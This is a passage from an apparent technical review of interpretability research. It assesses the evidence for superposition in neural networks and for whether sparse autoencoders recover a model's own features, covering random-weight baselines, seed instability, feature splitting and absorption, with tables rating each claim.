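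This limit applies to networks that must be able to handle any list, and a smaller network can be enough for a particular function. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes, for every pair of inputs, whether both are active. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. If few inputs are active overall, averaging the outputs of all the neurons that receive both members of a pair shows whether both are active.

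Whether training finds such solutions is less clear. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which they took as a sign of "compressed computation", with more functions than neurons. Jai Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the design of the experiment had added a mixture of the features to the target:

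y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where M is a fixed matrix. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. The low loss had depended on the mixture, so it was not evidence that the network computed 100 separate functions.

Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task with a clean target. When trained on squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises one large error more heavily than many small ones, the network spread its neurons over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

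Training can produce computation in superposition, but on this task it did so only with an unusual loss. Language models are trained with neither of these losses, and the experiments give little idea of whether such models compute in superposition. Probing cannot settle the question either, because Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers already make all the pairwise combinations readable. A successful probe for a combination therefore does not show that the network learned to compute it.

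### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, even though people most often cite such neurons as the sign of superposition in real models. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two features, one on each neuron, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere with each other.

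Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. The random starting weights sometimes favoured one neuron for several features. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, then kept those features on the same neuron. A third cause, which Bricken and colleagues calculated, is that a neuron that responds to two features gives a lower loss than a neuron that responds to one. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

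### Why sparse autoencoders are partly circular evidence

Sparse autoencoders extract far more latents than a layer has dimensions, and many seem to have a clear meaning. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls such results "direct empirical evidence for superposition". It cites the millions of features that Anthropic extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and argues that so many directions in so few dimensions must be nearly perpendicular to one another.

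However, the researchers choose the number of latents before training the autoencoder. Any dictionary with more entries than dimensions contains overlapping directions, whatever the network does. A large number of directions also need not be nearly perpendicular, since even a million could be bunched together. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. When Google's team released its Gemma Scope autoencoders, it noted that 30 million latents would not establish that 30 million features exist. Barez and colleagues add that these methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

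*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the original report on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic first published in 2024, claims more modestly that toy models show superposition happening "in at least some situations". Researchers who use autoencoders assume superposition and look for its results. The autoencoders' success makes that assumption more plausible but cannot replace a separate test.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes another way to find features, which reads them from the signs (positive or negative) of individual coordinates without training a dictionary. In models with 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions, it reports tens to hundreds of thousands of features, each typically using 15 to 106 coordinates. The paper attributes this capacity to the enormous number of possible sign patterns, though that number is weak evidence of how many patterns a model uses. It also says that the result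 does not refute superposition. Patterns that share coordinates can themselves be overlapping directions, so the two accounts differ mostly on how to read features.

### Neurons and compound words

Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition directly in neurons. They trained probes for more than 100 properties of text in the Pythia models and limited each probe to a few neurons. In early layers, they found neurons that responded to a compound word but not to other phrases containing one of its parts, much as a neuron might respond to "swimming pool" but not to "swimming lesson". The same neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other phrases.

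This is what one would expect if several polysemantic neurons together represented each compound. It shows that the neuron does not simply detect either of the two words. But each of the three neurons might detect some finer property that the compound happens to combine. The researchers did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons, which they said a proof by counting would require.

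In middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed to have a single job, such as detecting French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. A larger model may therefore depend very little on a neuron that appears monosemantic, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

### Predictions about model size

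If a model stores features in superposition and interference between them causes most of its loss, doubling the model's width should halve that loss, because the squared overlap between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in a toy model with many overlapping features, then fitted the loss of open language models to an inverse power of the width. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04 rather than the predicted 1, which means doubling the width leaves 53 per cent of the loss instead of 50.

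The result is close to the prediction, but the test provides little evidence about the features inside the network. Liu and colleagues counted each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the matrix that turns the final activation into scores. Overlap is unavoidable there because, by design, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has to share a few thousand dimensions. They did not measure the middle layers, where the hypothesis is most in doubt. The exponent predicted by the toy model also changes when some features are far more common than others.

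Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, followed up the idea by training language models of 152 shapes, from narrow and deep to wide and shallow, at 12 sizes of up to 50 million weights. They used a measure that combines how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its inputs with how much these responses overlap. Among models of equal size, the correlation between this measure and the loss was at least 0.95 from 10 million weights upwards, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million. Sun and colleagues stress that they are not counting features. A low value also does not mean that a network has learned features well. In their toy experiment, even the network with the most training data did no better than a constant guess, although the measured overlap had fallen.

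### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. Superposition may explain why such small changes work. Ordinary inputs activate few features, so interference stays small, but an attacker can nudge many features at once so that each adds a little to the same wrong answer. In the toy model, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

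Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism in small classifiers with a narrow layer. They calculated from the weights which small change would do the most damage, and standard attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks designed for one network also worked on others with similar overlaps. When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own dimension, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. The wider layer had more capacity as well as less overlap, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition can be enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it always does.

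Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis (2025) went further and proposed that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. If so, adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand attacks by including them in the training data, should reduce superposition. To test this, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, needed a measure that works when nobody knows the true features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

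F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the degree of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one latent accounts for 70 per cent of the activation and three others for 10 per cent each, F is only about 2.6. With two neurons, the degree of superposition would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

The measure correlated at 0.94 with the true degree of superposition in toy models. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks scored 1 or less, indicating no superposition. In Pythia-70M, scores were highest in the early MLP layers, which fits the findings about compound words.

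The prediction about adversarial training failed. In image classifiers ranging from simple networks to ResNet-18, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. The number rose when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, but fell when the task was hard or the network was small. Bereska and colleagues therefore reject the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. However, neither they nor Gorton and Lewis could count a network's features directly. The Bereska team's measure depends on the autoencoder having found the right features, and Gorton and Lewis based their conclusion about ResNet-18 on how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations.

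### Features that occur together

The standard toy model treats features as independent, but many real features are correlated. For example, texts that mention January are more likely to mention February. Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied toy models with correlated features and found that overlap between features can be helpful. If two features tend to be active together, each one's contribution to the other's read-out is often in the right direction. Their models arranged features in clusters and circles similar to those in language models when the layer was narrow or training penalized large weights.

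This offers another explanation for the circles of weekdays and months, which could be irreducible two-dimensional features. The network could instead have squeezed seven day features or twelve month features into a small space, arranged by how often they occur together. It also means that a common way of recognising superposition, looking only for large numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, could miss it where features are correlated.

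### What would settle the question

Barez and colleagues conclude that in large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". An audit by Mechanistic Validity rates it as validated in toy models but at best causally suggestive in real ones. One measurement the audit lists as missing is how much steering one feature also activates others. At the layer where a researcher adds a feature's direction, every overlapping read-out must change as a matter of arithmetic, so the informative test would be whether later layers behave as if the other features were faintly present.

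Shi and colleagues propose counting how many features from a list a single read-out can recover. Researchers would first fix the list, the layer, the set of texts, the type of read-out and the tolerance. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would establish superposition for that list. The survey found no such count for any trained network.

The features on the list must vary more or less independently of one another. If a layer stores two features at right angles, for example, a probe can also read their sum and their difference, which would make four "features" in two dimensions without any superposition. Researchers should also run the same probes on an untrained network, since random layers make many properties readable. A total just above d would not establish the hypothesis as Barez and colleagues define it, which is that features greatly outnumber dimensions.

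A failed search would not refute the hypothesis, because a better read-out might succeed. One study of a transformer that forecasts time series found that widening the autoencoder's dictionary changed performance by only 0.2 per cent on average, and concluded that superposition was unnecessary there, but the autoencoder may equally have missed the features. Refuting the hypothesis for a given list of features would require a proof that no permitted read-out can recover more than d of them. Refuting it for a whole layer would require finding at most d perpendicular directions, each with one meaning, that together account for everything the layer contributes to the model's output. The layer's polysemantic neurons would then be explained by those directions being rotated relative to the neurons.

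### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training can make a network store more features than it has dimensions | Toy models with known features, compared with linear networks | Confirmed |
| Training can make a network compute more functions than it has neurons | Intervention in a small network trained on fourth-power errors | Confirmed in a narrower form: on squared error, the same network dropped half of the functions |
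| Polysemantic neurons show that a layer is in superposition | Rotated features; networks with neurons to spare | Refuted as stated |
| The middle layers of large language models store many more features than they have dimensions | Sparse autoencoders and probes of neurons, but no count of recoverable features | Untested |
| Interference makes a language model's loss fall in inverse proportion to its width | Fits to open models, with tokens as features | Confirmed in a narrower form: the exponent is close to the prediction, but the cause is unknown |
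| Superposition can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples | Attacks on toy models and small classifiers | Confirmed in a narrower form: where a narrow layer forces features to overlap |
| Adversarial training always reduces superposition | Entropy of autoencoder latents in image classifiers | Refuted as stated, provided that the latents reflect the network's features |

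## Do sparse autoencoders find features with a single meaning?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition, so that each latent responds to one concept even where neurons respond to several. Many latents seem to have a single meaning. It is harder to show that these meanings reflect what the network learned, because similar latents also appear in networks with random weights.

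### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder converts an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, with one entry for each latent:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a matrix of weights, and b_d and b_e are lists of constants. After training, most entries of f are zero for any given input, so researchers call f a sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Column dᵢ of W_d is the direction of latent i, and the columns together form the dictionary. If only latents 7 and 90 are active, with values of 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is b_d + 2d₇ + 0.5d₉₀.

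Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in the latents. The directions are fixed at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f smaller and the directions longer.

Increasing the constant λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose an activation contains a single dictionary direction with strength a. The loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest when the latent's activation f equals a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

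The loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers can only hope that sparsity leads to latents with a single meaning. The sparsity penalty can also favour latents that combine features. Suppose "the" and "physics" have perpendicular directions, both with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent for "the" in physics texts, pointing between them, incurs only about 1.41λ. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts, though they suspected that the model itself was partly responsible.

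### The founding studies

Bricken and colleagues first examined a few latents whose meanings they could check automatically. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of all tokens but 81 per cent of those that activated the latent. That share rose from 25 per cent where the latent was barely active to 98 per cent where it was strongly active. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This check is independent of the autoencoder's training, which used only the activations and not their effects on the model's output.

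They had chosen these latents for being easy to test, so they also rated a random sample. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the examples that activate them most, so Jermyn used examples from the whole range of activation. Each latent or neuron could score up to 14 points, based on how confident Jermyn was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the activating text and the effects on output. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron represented.

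The difference is large, but it rests on a single rater from the team that developed the method. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were never or extremely rarely active. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the extremely rare ones and considered them a by-product of training. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by a separate team led by Hoagy Cunningham, also found latents more interpretable than neurons, in a somewhat larger model.

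*Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about one, four and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of this latent's activations for relevance to the bridge. Strong activations almost always occurred on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones occurred on references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

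When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its highest natural value, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of error in computer code but not to typing errors in English. Raising it made the model produce an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model respond to code with a real bug as if the bug weren't there. These interventions show that the latents affect behaviour in ways that match their apparent meanings. They don't show how much the latents contribute to behaviour at ordinary strengths, because a value of ten times the maximum never occurs naturally.

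The ratings measured specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the latent is active. The researchers found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent activates when the concept is present. A latent could have a single meaning and still fail to activate on most examples of it.

### What an interpretability score measures

People cannot rate millions of latents, so researchers use language models to do it. One model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new text. In simulation scoring, it predicts how strongly each token activates the latent. In detection scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the latent, and in fuzzing it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it.

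A high score means that a short description predicts the latent's activity on the chosen examples, but the description may still fail on ordinary text, because activating examples make up a much larger share of most tests than of ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in 1,000, and a description classifies 90 per cent of both active and inactive passages correctly. The description scores 90 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, but among 1,000 ordinary passages it produces about 100 false alarms and at most one correct detection. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their examples to reflect how rarely latents are active, many latents' scores fell close to zero.

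A high score also does not show that the network learned the concept or uses it. A latent that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, but a sparse autoencoder could learn such a latent from any network that receives a distinct vector for "file".

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They used fuzzing to score 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across layers, but random networks scored lower in the smallest models.

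They also ran the trained model with each token replaced by a new random vector, so that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors. Scores then fell almost to chance. The scoring therefore does detect structure, but much of this structure comes from the text and is still present in an untrained network.

Sparse structure in the input could survive passing through a random network. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but the sparse code z stays the same, so an autoencoder could still find it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which this calculation leaves out. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, the outputs of random networks were fairly easy to encode sparsely whether or not the inputs were, so random networks might also add sparse structure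 of their own.

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Jermyn rated latents from the trained model higher, but the median automated activation score was higher for the shuffled one. More of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues cite this study as one where automated scores distinguished trained from random networks. This holds for its test of the latents' effects on output, but not for its test of when latents activate, which is the kind Heap and colleagues used. In the output test, median accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained model and 50 per cent, or chance, for the shuffled one.

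Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but not in random ones. This suggests that the trained models' later layers contain more abstract features, but a wide spread alone doesn't prove abstraction, because the random-vector control also had high entropy.

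Heap and colleagues emphasise that autoencoders may still capture what trained models have learned. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that, in chess, autoencoders recovered meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks do better on language than on chess because a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, while useful chess concepts need not be rare. A comment on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers, who considered Heap and colleagues' result valid but partly due to the scoring procedure.

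### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One baseline fixed the decoder at random values, so every latent had a random direction. Another fixed the encoder at random weights, which determined the inputs that activated each latent most strongly. A soft-frozen baseline let the decoder directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

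The best baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72). Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other text, and measures how accurately a classifier can recognise the concept from that latent alone. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

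No single baseline achieved all three results. The probing score came from fixed directions, drawn at random to match the overall spread of real activations, while the editing score came from the soft-frozen baseline. The soft-frozen baseline still allows a lot of learning. Its encoder is unrestricted, and interpretability scores depend only on when latents activate, which the encoder controls. Its directions can also learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees, to

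d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u can be any direction perpendicular to it. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the restricted latents have practically no chance of coming within 37 degrees of an arbitrary true feature. That rules out close matches, but not partial ones like these.

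They also ran versions with tighter limits, which help show how much the learned directions matter. The table gives results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents per token.

| Largest turn from a random start | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
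| 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Sparse probing hardly depends on learned directions, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance. Fixed random directions even did slightly better than partly free ones. Causal editing depends much more on learned directions. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Fixed random directions achieved little on that scale, but most of the effect returned once the directions could turn by 18 degrees.

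Even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing in layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, so a baseline that matches them there has matched a method that barely works. The claim that the baselines match full training is also too strong statistically. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The comparisons that found no significant difference are weak evidence that the methods are equal, because there were only three training runs of each kind.

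The interpretability results are harder to dismiss, because about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder, where the latents' preferred inputs are essentially random. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. Their evidence supports this more limited conclusion, since a measure on which random components can score well is little help in judging whether the learned features are good or bad.

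### Data with known features

Synthetic data allows a direct test, because researchers know which features an autoencoder should find. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8.

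| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally common, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK did so even though it recovered only three of the 3,200 features. When feature frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71 per cent.

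In the second setting, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, and the autoencoders found almost only the most common features. The most common 9 per cent of features accounted for about 59 per cent of all activity, so an autoencoder could reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the rest. But researchers may most want to find rare features, such as signs of unusual and dangerous behaviour.

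The test is demanding because many features share few dimensions. The earlier formula, k ln(n/k), roughly estimates how many dimensions a search for the sparsest explanation needs. It gives about 101 here, almost exactly the number available, but about 980 for the Gemma autoencoders, whose activations have 2,304. Language models may therefore be less crowded than this artificial data. In easier synthetic tests, including one by Heap and colleagues, autoencoders recovered nearly all the features when λ was in the right range. But TopK succeeded even on this test when features were equally common, so crowding did not make that task impossible, and the other designs failed at it because of how they learn.

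TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With k = 100, the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others. On real activations from Gemma, however, frozen versions of TopK came about as close to their fully trained counterparts as frozen versions of the other designs did. Nobody yet knows whether TopK finds more of a language model's features or is just better suited to these artificial ones.

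*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, along with activations from real models. It found that performance depended heavily on the training procedure, so a low recovery rate may reflect how an autoencoder was trained rather than a limit of the method.

### Testing the tests

Several teams have begun to test the measures themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing measures. It scored copies of autoencoders saved throughout training. Some scores fell as training progressed, which suggests that they measure quality poorly, unless training makes autoencoders worse.

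*The Signs Were Always There* compared a trained autoencoder on sparse probing with a dictionary of 16,000 concepts, built from a language model's output matrix without running any text through the model. With one dictionary entry per concept, probes were 83.7 per cent accurate using this dictionary and 89.1 per cent accurate using the autoencoder. With 50 entries, the two were equally accurate. The output matrix is itself a product of the language model's training, so the dictionary isn't a null baseline. But the result shows that a dictionary can score well on sparse probing without being trained to reconstruct activations.

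The most convincing evidence for individual latents still comes from combining several tests, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference on each measure. Unlike a high score alone, that difference would show how much learning contributed.

### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
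|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders find some latents that, when strongly active, respond almost only to one concept | Checks against known scripts and comparison with neurons; removal and steering | Confirmed |
| A typical latent is easier to interpret than a typical neuron | Blind human ratings in a one-layer model; automated scores in Claude 3 Sonnet | Confirmed |
| A latent has the same single meaning at every level of activation | Weak activations of the latents for Arabic and the Golden Gate Bridge | Refuted as stated |
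| A high interpretability score shows that a latent reflects something the network learned | Transformers with random weights | Refuted as stated |
| Good reconstruction shows that an autoencoder has found the true features | Synthetic data with known features | Refuted as stated |
| Random directions work as well as learned ones | Autoencoders with frozen decoders | Refuted as stated, although sparse probing barely distinguishes them |
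| Sparse autoencoders find most of a large language model's features | None, because nobody has an independent list of those features | Untested |

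## Are sparse autoencoder features the model's own units?

A dictionary could describe a model's activations using latents that each have a single, clear meaning but play no part in the model's computation. Similarly, hue, saturation and brightness describe a picture on a screen exactly, although the screen produces it by mixing red, green and blue light.

A small 2026 experiment at Anthropic, which Shi and colleagues review, shows that a latent's apparent meaning can reveal little about its role. Researchers assembled ten groups of three to five transcoder latents that activate on similar text but can have different effects. They then asked a language model to pick the latent that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activates each latent most, and 0.381 when it also saw which later latents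 each one influences.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and indivisible. If sparse autoencoder latents were canonical, separate training runs would find the same latents, the dictionary would leave out nothing important, and no latent would break down into others. Ideally, canonical units would also be useful for detecting and changing concepts, but usefulness is a less direct test because a description can be useful without matching the model's own units.

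### Training from a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. The researchers paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

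Only 42 per cent of latents were shared between dictionaries trained with different seeds. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Chance cannot explain the matches, since the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent in Pythia's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. Across nine dictionaries, each trained with a different seed, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to fragments inside longer words.

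Leask and colleagues found much better agreement. When they trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents on GPT-2 small, 94 per cent of latents in one had a close match in the other. Their dictionaries were much smaller and used the older design with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that both differences increase agreement, so the two results are compatible.

Autoencoders can also look more stable than they are when they share starting weights. Google DeepMind used the same seed for all its Gemma Scope autoencoders, which probably inflated the agreement that another team found between neighbouring layers. According to Shi and colleagues, the reported stability of a design called the archetypal autoencoder came from identical starting weights, and the design was no more stable than others when each run started independently.

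Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. Most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from stable latents. Unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. As a group, however, they occupied similar subspaces in every run. Two runs might represent the same information in the same ten-dimensional subspace but use different directions within it. A description of one unstable latent may therefore apply only to the dictionary it came from.

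*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can perform well overall without learning reproducible features.

### Latents that split or fall silent

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Both are understandable, but splitting does not prove that the model makes the same distinction. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. The training objective can therefore reward splitting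 even when the data contains no further clusters.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. For the word "short", the activation is s + t. As in the earlier example of "the" in physics texts, the sparsity penalty is lower if a single latent points between the two directions and reconstructs "short" by itself. The latent for "starts with S" then only has to stay silent on this word, which its encoder can achieve by computing

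ReLU(s·x − t·x)

The latent for "starts with S" is now 0 for "short" and 1 for other words that start with S. The reconstruction shows no sign of a problem, and nobody would guess this exception from the latent's description.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe identified its first letter. A separate latent for "short" activated instead. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, but it activated about five times as strongly as the general latent usually does, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" signal.

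Ablating the latent for "short" lowered the score for the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The latent was therefore carrying the information about the first letter.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, at average rates of up to about 35 per cent, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates depend on thresholds set by hand and cover only spelling, but the cause appears to be general. In a toy experiment with four perpendicular features, an autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. The experiment involved no superposition, so the training objective caused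 the problem. A latent that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps, which would make it unreliable for monitoring.

Leask and colleagues tried to divide latents directly by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each direction from about four of the 2,304 directions in its own dictionary. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

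This shows that latents have related directions but is weaker evidence that they are compounds. A model could have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction is close to those for other scientists. The meta-SAE also left about 45 per cent of the variance in the directions unexplained, and Leask and colleagues did not test whether the model computes with the parts. Absorption is a better counterexample because the evidence for it includes an intervention on the model.

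### What dictionaries leave out

Leask and colleagues tested what a small dictionary misses by adding latents to it from a larger one. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 small. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents (43 per cent), including one that responded to "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent.

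Researchers often give the share of missing latents as about a third, as Lin and Liu (2026) do in *Position*, a critique of causal claims in interpretability. That figure probably comes from an earlier forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* by Bussmann and Leask. The post's summary gives 35 per cent, but the post also counts 657 of 1,536, which is about 43 per cent. The post reports that 628 of the 657 reduced the error when added individually, while most latents that did have a counterpart increased it. The missing latents therefore contained new information and were not just finer versions of old ones.

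Even large dictionaries leave an error, and it affects the model. A common measure is the share of loss recovered:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

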